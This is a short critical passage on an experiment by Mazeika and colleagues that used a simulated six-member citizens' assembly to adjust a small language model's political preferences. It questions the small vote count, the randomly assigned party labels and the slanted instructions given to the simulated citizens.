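The assembly is a poor substitute for a real one. Its members vote separately and never hear each other's arguments, though hearing them is the main purpose of an assembly. Six votes are also very few. If 60 per cent of citizens favour an outcome, six chosen at random will give it a majority only 54 per cent of the time, with a tie 28 per cent of the time and a majority against it 18 per cent. The researchers also assigned parties at random, so a citizen's politics has no connection with their age, state or income, whereas in reality it does.

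The instructions to the simulated citizens also have a political slant. They tell Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, both of which push the assembly to the right. Part of the apparent reduction in left-leaning bias may therefore come from these instructions. Mazeika and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and it does show that a small model's stated preferences are easy to change. But if several developers trained their models on the same assembly, any slant in its instructions would affect all of those models.
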